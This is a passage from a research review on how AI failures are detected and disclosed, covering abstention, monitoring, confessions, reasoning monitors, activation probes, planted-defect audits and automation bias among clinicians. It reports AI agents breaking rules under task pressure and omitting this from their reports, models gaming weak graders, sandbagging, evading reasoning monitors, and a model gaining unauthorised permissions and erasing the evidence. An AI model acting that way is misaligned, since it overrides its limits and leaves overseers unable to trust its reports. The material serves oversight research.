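A deployer can choose the cut-off from data. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses questions with known answers to estimate the error rate at each possible cut-off, adds a margin for chance, and picks the most permissive cut-off that stays within the user's limit. This works only while new questions resemble the old ones. A hospital that set a cut-off for the sepsis tool before data started to go missing would have needed to reset it afterwards.

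How much a model's errors fall when it declines questions it is unsure about varies with the questions and with how its confidence is scored. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested small open models, including Qwen-7B. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, 37.5% of Qwen-7B's answers were wrong under the better scoring method when it answered the 80% of questions it was surest about. When it answered only half, 25.7% were still wrong. On a set of science questions, the model could answer 46% with a 10% error rate when it checked its own answers, compared with under 1% when a simpler score was used. The same self-check brought only a modest gain on TruthfulQA, so a deployer cannot assume that a score tested on one kind of question will work on another.

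The way a system combines its evidence can also affect how much abstaining reduces errors. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), two methods computed a final score from the same evidence, supplied by Anthropic's Claude Opus. At one setting, abstaining reduced errors nearly three times as much with the more elaborate method as with a simple average.

Confidence scores miss errors that the system makes with high confidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge which of several texts came from a teenager. In one format, DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate of the six and stated the highest confidence, so a confidence cut-off would have let through many of its mistakes. Scores also cannot reveal that a scan never reached the tool, because the tool produces no score for it.

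### Monitoring in use

Monitoring draws on what the system did, what data it received and what happened afterwards. Logs of its actions are available immediately. Drift tests, which compare recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones, take somewhat longer, and outcomes can take months to appear.

The strongest recent evidence on logs comes from *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents in simulated offices. In each of its 97 scenarios, an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule, for example by paying an invoice that lacked a second signature. The researchers ran 12 open models almost 14,000 times. They detected violations by using code to check the tools' logs and whether the protected item had changed, rather than relying on the agents' own accounts.

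When the rule was in an internal document, the models broke it in 32.2% of runs. The figure rose to 43.6% when the software included an instruction to keep going until the task was complete. Many violations did not appear in the models' final reports, so a manager who read only the reports would have missed them.

The code could recognise violations because the researchers had specified in advance which item the agent must leave alone. A business would have to do the same for its own rules. Looking only for commands that its software had blocked would not be enough. In 52 of the 178 violations that the researchers examined more closely, the agent found its normal route blocked and used an emergency option, which the software accepted.

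A drift test can be run without knowing the correct answers. A hospital can track the share of missing laboratory results, the average risk score or the number of alerts per hundred patients, and investigate when one of these changes. Such a test might have given early warning of the sepsis tool's decline, because missing data increased as accuracy fell. But a change in the inputs does not prove that a tool has become worse, since patients may be healthier than before.

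Checking a tool's outputs against outcomes measures its accuracy directly, but requires many cases. Suppose a hospital uses a tool that has been right 90% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital needs about 250 cases with confirmed outcomes. At 50 cases a month, that takes five months. Detecting a fall to 80% takes about 70 cases.

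A busier hospital could repeat the test every month, but false alarms would add up. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 46% chance of at least one a year even if the tool had not changed. The hospital could use a stricter threshold to reduce them, but it would detect real changes more slowly.

Software updates call for a different check, running the same cases through the old and new versions. Kasneci and Kasneci propose tracking how often systems get worse after updates and slipping test cases with known answers into ordinary work, but they did not measure how well either works. Developers can also replay real conversations with a model, which *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* lists among the methods that measure misbehaviour more accurately.

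Monitoring does not detect failures that never show up in the data people collect, such as a lung nodule that the system misses and nobody later confirms. It also cannot reveal a tendency that appears only in situations the system has not yet encountered.

### Self-reports

A self-report is a statement by a model about its own conduct, either in its normal output or in a separate answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

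During training, one grader scores the main answer for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. Another scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats and then confesses can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for confessing.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training models to confess might produce honesty even with imperfect graders. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50% chance. Training will favour the trick. A false denial in the confession might also fool its grader half the time. But an honest admission can point to the exact trick, which makes it easy to verify, so it earns more reward than a denial as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time.

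OpenAI tested whether a model would confess to failures that a weak grader missed. The grader was bad at counting words, and one task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to fool the grader by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. Over the same period, its confessions became more accurate, even though the same grader scored them, and it eventually admitted nearly all of these failures.

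Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports a false-negative rate of 4.4%, defining a false negative as a case in which the model broke its instructions and did not confess. If the 4.4% is a share of all answers, the share of violations missed is higher. For example, a model that broke its instructions in 20% of its answers would have failed to confess 22% of those violations (4.4 out of 20).

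Almost all the missed cases occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake. Confessions are therefore better at revealing shortcuts than honest errors. If a lawyer's AI tool produced a false citation without any sign of a problem, its confession would probably not mention it. Barak and colleagues add that a model may honestly answer what it is asked in a confession and still omit a problem nobody thought to ask about.

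A model's honesty about its failures may not carry over from one version to the next. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on an arithmetic puzzle 20 times, using the same procedure each time and rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models all solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. They falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures.

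Even tiny rounding differences in arithmetic could change how often the trained model admitted failure. The instability also appeared in larger models, although their ability to solve the puzzles varied more too. Feng and colleagues made reporting much more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour when it failed, but this made the small model worse at the puzzles. Their basic training, unlike OpenAI's method, did not reward admitting failure, so the results do not show that OpenAI's confessions are equally unstable. They do suggest that developers should retest self-reports after each round of training.

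Later methods are designed to separate the reporter from the model's normal work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an honest reporter stored in an add-on that is switched off while the model produces its main answer, so training the reporter cannot change that answer.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviours in hundreds of models and used those models to train a similar add-on, which makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. They then applied the add-on to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in its grader. With the add-on, the model described 16 of its 52 known behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but it never stated the goal behind them.

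Models can also confess to things they don't do. According to *Did you lie?* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four planted traits it did not have on 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. An investigator therefore needs to know how often a similar model without the trait would make the same confession.

Shenoy and colleagues provide such a comparison for sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability in a test. With the add-on, sandbagging models reported this kind of behaviour in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. If one model in ten sandbags and an investigator takes one response from each, only about 19% of the positive reports would come from sandbagging models. Taking many responses from the same model would give a clearer answer if the normal rate of such reports for that model were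 known.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another AI model can read these steps for signs of a mistake, a shortcut or a broken rule.

The office test suggests that the steps agents take often contain useful evidence. Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 examine a sample of runs in which agents broke a rule from an internal document while under pressure to finish. In 87 of 98 cases, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The research agents in Epoch AI's experiment likewise described the misleading reruns in their logs, but played them down or omitted them in their final reports.

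But a monitor that searched only for mentions of the rule would raise many false alarms. In 88% of the sampled runs where agents stopped instead of breaking a rule, they gave the rule or a missing approval as the reason. The monitor would also need the logs to compare what the agent wrote with what it then did.

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Researchers can test this by adding a misleading hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the model writes down some other reason for it, the reasoning is not faithful.

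Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, cite research showing that a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable explanation of its behaviour. They also describe a case from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which a reading of the model's internal state suggested that it was reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned one.

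Unlike a confession, written reasoning may reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues gave monitors the confession, the reasoning or both, and measured how well they detected influences such as a hint. In many cases, monitors did worse with the confession than with the reasoning. However, confessions are meant to report wrongdoing, and these tests mostly concerned other influences.

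Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that models trained on descriptions of reasoning monitors learned to evade them. A developer can also train a model to behave badly without any written deliberation, which leaves nothing for a monitor to find. Reasoning based on a false belief, such as the belief that an invented legal case is real, may look sound.

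### Internal activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recognise a pattern in them, such as one that tends to accompany deception. The probe scores each piece of text for that pattern.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) used probes to look for models that were deliberately underperforming. The probes correctly flagged one such model on many tasks, but also flagged harmless models that the researchers had trained to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The investigators found it hard to tell which warnings to trust.

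Newer tools produce sentences instead of scores. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that uses two models. The first turns an activation into an English description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate, so researchers do not have to supply correct descriptions of the activations.

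Anthropic uses the tool to audit models before releasing them. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain permissions it did not have and then removed the evidence. According to Bazzani and Mossing, the tool described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

Researchers can also use the tool to look for signs that a model has recognised a test. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports such signs in fewer than 1% of real conversations with Claude. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026) reports a rate of 26% on a set of coding tests. One would expect a higher rate in tests, but both figures measure how often the tool detected these signs, and nobody knows the true rates.

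Dubach also notes that the descriptions get some of their style from the initial training, for which another Claude model imagined what a model's thoughts would sound like. A description that reads like an inner monologue is therefore not evidence that the model has one.

Bazzani and Mossing tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. In one test, they gave the model clerical tasks that required a broken tool and kept the cases in which it invented a result without saying so. The method's descriptions sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggested that the model had represented the result internally as fake. But scores on this test varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use it to compare versions of the method.

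They also found that more training could make the tool less useful. After early improvement, its descriptions of how the model solved maths problems got worse, even though its reconstructions kept getting better. Rewarding true statements for a short period reduced false claims in the descriptions, but doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague.

False claims are a serious limitation because they can be hard to distinguish from true ones. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructing model to choose between pairs of descriptions. The model chose the right description over one of a different activation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the model chose the true version only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would average 50%, and with 35 comparisons the difference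 could be due to chance.

The judge could see the original activation, which a human reader cannot, and the false claims were about the conversation, which is easier to check than a model's intentions. The experiment covered only one version of the tool. Still, the result makes sense, because the tool is never trained to rule out a similar but false description.

Describing the activation at every word of a long conversation also takes too much computation. Averaging activations over a stretch of text reduces the number of descriptions, but it can hide brief signals, because a signal at only one of 64 positions gets 1/64 of the weight in the average. A fabrication that runs through a whole paragraph is easier to detect this way than a brief one.

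Activations also cannot reveal information they do not contain. For example, a medical tool that receives incomplete records may show nothing unusual in its activations. Bazzani and Mossing cite work in which several tools for reading activations were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change in the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

### Audits with planted defects

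Nobody knows how many hidden defects an ordinary model has, so a failed search proves little. Researchers therefore plant a defect in a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is.

In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how graders reward answers and to keep this goal secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human investigators discovered the goal. The result was encouraging, but the study tested only one model, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the exercise.

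Anthropic then replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The agents needed tools for searching the training data and reading the model's internals to succeed. The researchers had used the same model while developing the agent, which may have improved the results.

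A separate agent held hundreds of conversations with test models and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It produced many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to review.

AuditBench extends the approach to 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or claiming a program is complete when it only fakes the expected test results. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

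With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best added tool, which used another AI model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Across all tools, the agent averaged 22.2% on the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from examples and had stricter training against confessing it.

Tools that used internal activations helped on some models, but they did worse than the best methods based on inputs and outputs. Sometimes a tool produced the right clue, but the agent ignored or misread it. In other cases, misleading output led the agent to investigate problems that did not exist.

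The add-on from Shenoy and colleagues later reached 59% on the same benchmark, compared with 53% for the next-best method in their comparison. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the real improvement may be small.

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, took models with planted secrets and trained fresh copies of the original model on those models' answers to ordinary questions. The copies often picked up the secret behaviour but were less likely to conceal it. When a prompt directly encouraged disclosure, the models with planted secrets disclosed the behaviour in about 22% of responses and the copies in about 65%.

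The higher figure somewhat overstates the method's success because it uses the point in training when each copy revealed the most. To check for false confessions, the researchers also trained a copy on answers from a model with no secret. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, it falsely confessed at most 1.5% of the time, but for the other two it did so up to 16.5% of the time. The method worked much less well when the copy came from a smaller model, so an outside investigator would need access to a suitable version of the original.

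Every model in AuditBench has a planted defect, so it cannot measure how often investigators would accuse a sound model. An exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute with the research organisation FAR.AI and a researcher from Anthropic addressed this. One team prepared two models that underperformed on purpose and three harmless decoys with distracting habits. Another team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart.

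Taylor and colleagues report that the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and mistook all three decoys for sandbagging models. After another 80 person-hours, and with permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected on average from tossing a coin for each model.

Training on a single correct example restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. So a developer can remove this kind of defect without knowing which models had it.

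Planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones because researchers add them through brief, narrow training, or harder to find because researchers also train the models to hide them. Most of these tests also used models far weaker than the best now available. A 58% success rate on AuditBench is useful for comparing tools, but it does not mean an audit would find 58% of the hidden defects in a commercial product.

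### What a deployer can do alone

A deployer's options depend on how it obtains the model. If it runs a model with public weights and has the expertise, it can read activations and attach add-ons, but it usually still lacks the training data. A hospital or law firm that buys a finished product typically sees only the inputs, the outputs and whatever else the developer chooses to display.

Even methods that do not read activations may require more access than a chat window provides. The best AuditBench tool requires control over the raw text that enters the model, without the usual conversation format, and many commercial products do not allow this.

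| Method | What a deployer can do alone | What needs the developer's access or help |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores and abstention | Compare displayed scores with outcomes and set a cut-off | Provide scores if the product shows none, and improve how they rank answers |
| Monitoring in use | Keep action logs, count missing inputs and check outcomes | Announce updates, identify versions and supply logs from inside the product |
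| Self-reports | Ask the system about its errors and compare its answers with the logs | Train confessions, attach a reporting add-on and retest after each round of training |
| Written reasoning | Read it and compare it with actions, if the product shows it in full | Provide the full reasoning if the product hides or summarises it |
| Internal activations | Nothing, unless the model's weights are available | Run probes or description tools, or give an auditor access to do so |
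| Audits with planted defects | Investigate the product through chat and plant errors in test inputs | Plant defects in copies of the model, search the training data and control the raw input |

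## Do people catch failures once a system shows them?

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received only unaltered recommendations. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the other group. These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice, so the effect on the other three was probably larger.

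Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it independently. An influential 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed the bias to how people divide limited attention. That may be why trained professionals are prone to it too.

The doctors had no indicator of which recommendations were wrong. The case for a duty to reveal failures depends on the assumption that people would do better with one. That assumption needs testing, because the operators in Allen v. Heil had a safe way to inspect their dryer and stopped using it.

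### Sources, explanations and confidence scores

An AI tool can cite its sources so that users can check its answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested such a tool with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the tool's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

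Their response to the advice depended heavily on whether a source seemed to support it.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the tool | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted the correct advice | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Tool wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the correct answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

The second row covers only 48 decisions, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. Still, a wrong answer that a real source appears to support is harder to catch than the invented court cases in Roberto Mata's brief, because looking up the source may only reassure the reader.

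Automation bias does not always cause much harm overall. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations and improved more often. But the 0.6% is a share of all observations, including the many in which the tool was right and could not have misled anyone.

Explanations have had mixed results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Some worked alone, and others saw output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

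When both GPT-4's top diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed the diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% in the other two groups. All three groups followed correct, correctly explained diagnoses 88% to 91% of the time. The list therefore led to more errors without noticeably increasing radiologists' acceptance of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can make a list seem complete.

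Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a short answer. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it had no significant benefit on cases where the advice was equally good or equally bad in every format. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not solve the problem.

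Confidence scores did no better in an experiment with 192 people who did not work in medicine. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave them eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indicator of uncertainty. The others saw a single uncertainty score, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on the words with the highest uncertainty.

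None of the indicators made people significantly more accurate. Highlighting uncertain words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, with somewhat more agreement on both right and wrong answers. People who saw scores for each step searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% without an indicator. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The quality of the scores may partly explain the lack of improvement, since language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately did not select the more reliable ones.

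### General and specific warnings

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can make users more cautious overall but can't help them decide which answers to check.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read a response, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. They changed 15.9% of their diagnoses when the response carried the warning and 15.3% when it did not. Both groups rarely followed the advice, so a warning had little room to make them more cautious. Because the cases were ambiguous, the experiment also could not measure whether a warning helps people catch errors.

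More detailed general information about AI's risks can reduce trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with cards describing particular risks of using AI for health information. The cards reduced trust among 500 participants by a little under half a standard deviation. Overall, they did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI, although those who already knew more about AI did gain confidence. The experiment measured attitudes, and people who trust a system less may still miss its errors.

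One participant in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. Participants also rated a disclaimer's influence no higher when one appeared at the top of an AI answer than when there was none. In the survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), people disliked vague warnings and preferred wording that told them to verify the results, but this preference does not show that they would do so.

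The best result for a general warning comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), which gave 400 people difficult logic questions from a law school admission test. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The figures below cover only questions where a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| What came with the advice | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice resisted |
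|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 66% | 44% |
| A reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighting on uncertain words | 52% | 62% |
| An explanation with the answer left out | 58% | 63% |

The reminder was the only addition that significantly improved the overall balance between following good advice and resisting bad advice. It did not improve that balance on a second task, in which participants estimated the number of beans in a jar. Participants saw the reminder only a few times, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people might learn to ignore it.

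Highlighting helped people resist wrong advice, but they also seemed to reject more correct advice, although that increase was not statistically significant. Whether highlighting improves decisions overall depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a person and an AI disagree 100 times, and the AI is right in 50 of those disagreements. At the rates in the table, the person would make 55 good decisions with no addition and 57 with highlighting. If the AI is right in 90 of the disagreements, the numbers are 64 and 53. People would probably behave differently with a more reliable AI, but indiscriminate caution does more harm as models improve.

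A warning tied to a particular output worked better in a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with access to recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three AI models from different families. Physicians who saw these indicators scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

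The true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the traffic light and the accuracy figure. Other models may also recognise planted errors more easily than ChatGPT's natural errors, which those models might also make. Even so, the trial is good evidence that professionals can use a specific warning if it points to the right cases.

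*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), similarly found that general warnings had the weakest and least consistent effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people find errors in three kinds of task. These descriptions are less precise than a warning about a specific answer, but a developer can provide them without a real-time detector.

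Seeing one failure does not make people watchful for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people reviewed software tasks completed by AI agents. Some of the work contained a defect that gave no sign, and some failed an automatic check, which produced a visible warning. Participants caught 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that one uneventful task may be enough for people to relax.

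### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the loss of attention that follows too many false or unimportant alarms. Hospitals have dealt with it for years because their prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined studies of these alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alerts can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that matter.

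Overriding an alert is not necessarily a mistake. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020, or 92.2%. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and that they would adjust the dose (27.1%). Some of those doctors were presumably acting on the warning, while others may have picked whichever reason let them dismiss the alert fastest. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues examined, the share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

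Doctors accept alerts more readily when the alerts tell them something new. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that a patient's genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 63% of these alerts overall, but only 40% for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, compared with about 96% for the rest. The alerts did not take into account whether a patient had already tolerated the drug, and doctors may have reasoned that a patient who had would probably do so again.

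Override rates are not always high. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* examined 46,212 medication alerts in Saudi Arabia and found that doctors accepted between 71% and 78% of them, depending on the type of visit.

Accepting an alert matters only if it helps patients, and *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes the effect of drug-interaction software on patients as unproven. So even after decades of such alerts, it is hard to show that revealing a danger prevents harm.

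### Why most alerts about rare errors are false

In many of the experiments with AI advice, about half the advice was wrong. Serious errors should be far rarer in a working product, which creates a problem for any detector.

Suppose 1 in every 1,000 outputs is seriously wrong, and a detector catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are seriously wrong, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the other 99,900, so only about 1 in 23 of its 2,088 alerts is real.

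In general, if p is the share of outputs that are wrong, s the share of wrong outputs the detector catches and f the share of acceptable outputs it flags, then:

share of alerts that are real = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

When p is very small, most alerts are false unless f is very small too. A developer could reduce f, or show alerts only for high-stakes outputs. If 5,000 of the 100,000 outputs are high-stakes and include half of the serious errors, one in 100 high-stakes outputs contains a serious error.

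| Alert system | Real errors flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Detector that catches every error | 100 | 1,998 | 5% |
| False-alarm rate cut from 2% to 0.2% | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| Original detector, high-stakes outputs only | 45 | 99 | 31% |
| High-stakes outputs only, with a 0.2% false-alarm rate | 45 | 10 | 82% |

Catching more errors barely changes the share of alerts that are real, because false alerts come from the much larger number of acceptable outputs. Reducing false alerts raises that share far more. Limiting alerts to high-stakes cases raises it just as much, but misses half of the serious errors.

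The shorter list may still be the better choice, even though it omits half of the 90 real errors that the original detector flags. If staff dismissed 80% of the original detector's alerts at random, which is close to the average override rate for drug alerts, they would look into only 18 of those errors. If having fewer alerts led them to investigate all 144 on the shorter list, they would look into 45. At five minutes per alert, checking the full list would take 174 hours, and checking the shorter one would take 12.

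A real detector's flags can be right more than 4% of the time where errors are more common. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined 606 flags that an automatic checker had raised on AI answers about heart disease. Of these, 284 (47%) were true hallucinations, meaning false statements by the AI. A reviewer would have found no hallucination behind the rest, of which 235 were mistakes by the checker and 87 involved a different source or a different version of the guidelines.

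### Can better design help?

General warnings and frequent alerts have had poor results, but other approaches might work better. Designers can make users think before they accept an answer, send fewer alerts and rank them, and give reviewers time and authority.

Bo and colleagues tested a forced check by leaving the answer out of the AI's explanation, so participants had to work it out. On the logic questions, this increased resistance to wrong advice from 44% to 63%. But on the bean-counting task, participants became less willing to adjust their estimates towards helpful advice. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on the original question. A forced check is therefore easier to justify for a large payment or a surgical decision than for every email.

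Kasneci and Kasneci propose another kind of forced check, in which reviewers must justify high-stakes decisions in their own words. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) offers some indirect support for making people think independently. It observed 77 people completing tasks with an AI that supplied planted misinformation. Those whose work contained less of this misinformation tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after checking the AI's response. But careful people may work that way anyway, and a careless reviewer could submit the AI's explanation as their justification.

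One hospital's experience gives some support to the case for fewer alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large academic hospital whose system generated an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to be more selective, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept them. The paper does not say how much acceptance rose or whether patients did better.

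Ranking the remaining alerts can direct attention to the most likely errors. In the heart-disease study, the researchers ran the questions under four conditions. Of the items that the checker flagged in all four, 56% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those it flagged in only one. A display could list the items flagged in all four first. The traffic light in Qazi and colleagues' trial also graded its warnings, but the trial did not compare it with an ungraded warning, so it remains uncertain whether grading itself helps.

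There is less evidence on whether more time helps. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, and the planted errors still misled many of them. In the logic task, participants spent longest on the advice when it left out the answer, yet the quick reminder produced the best balance. Extra time may not help someone much if they don't know what to check. But a reviewer who gets hundreds of alerts a day could not check them properly even with a perfect indicator.

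In these experiments, the doctors and radiologists had the final say on each answer and could reject the AI's advice without persuading a manager or delaying a patient's treatment. The results therefore don't show what happens when reviewers lack that authority, and reviewers in ordinary workplaces may act on fewer of the errors they notice. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that human review can be nominal if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, and they propose that riskier actions by AI agents should wait for a person's explicit approval. A reviewer could then stop an action by doing nothing, whereas a doctor who ignores a drug alert usually lets the prescription go ahead. But if nearly every request is harmless, reviewers could come to approve them as habitually as doctors override alerts.

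## What do AI and sector laws already require developers to reveal?

In Qazi and colleagues' trial, the researchers put a traffic light beside each recommendation for the physicians who did better. A hospital that buys an AI tool gets only what the developer chooses to supply or the law requires. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed requirements. Three US states have passed laws on the most powerful models, and American health care has its own rules. These laws differ in what developers must reveal, to whom and when, and in whether they cover failures the developer has not found yet. They apply even if no one is hurt, unlike liability to injured people under laws such as the EU's Product Liability Directive.

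### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

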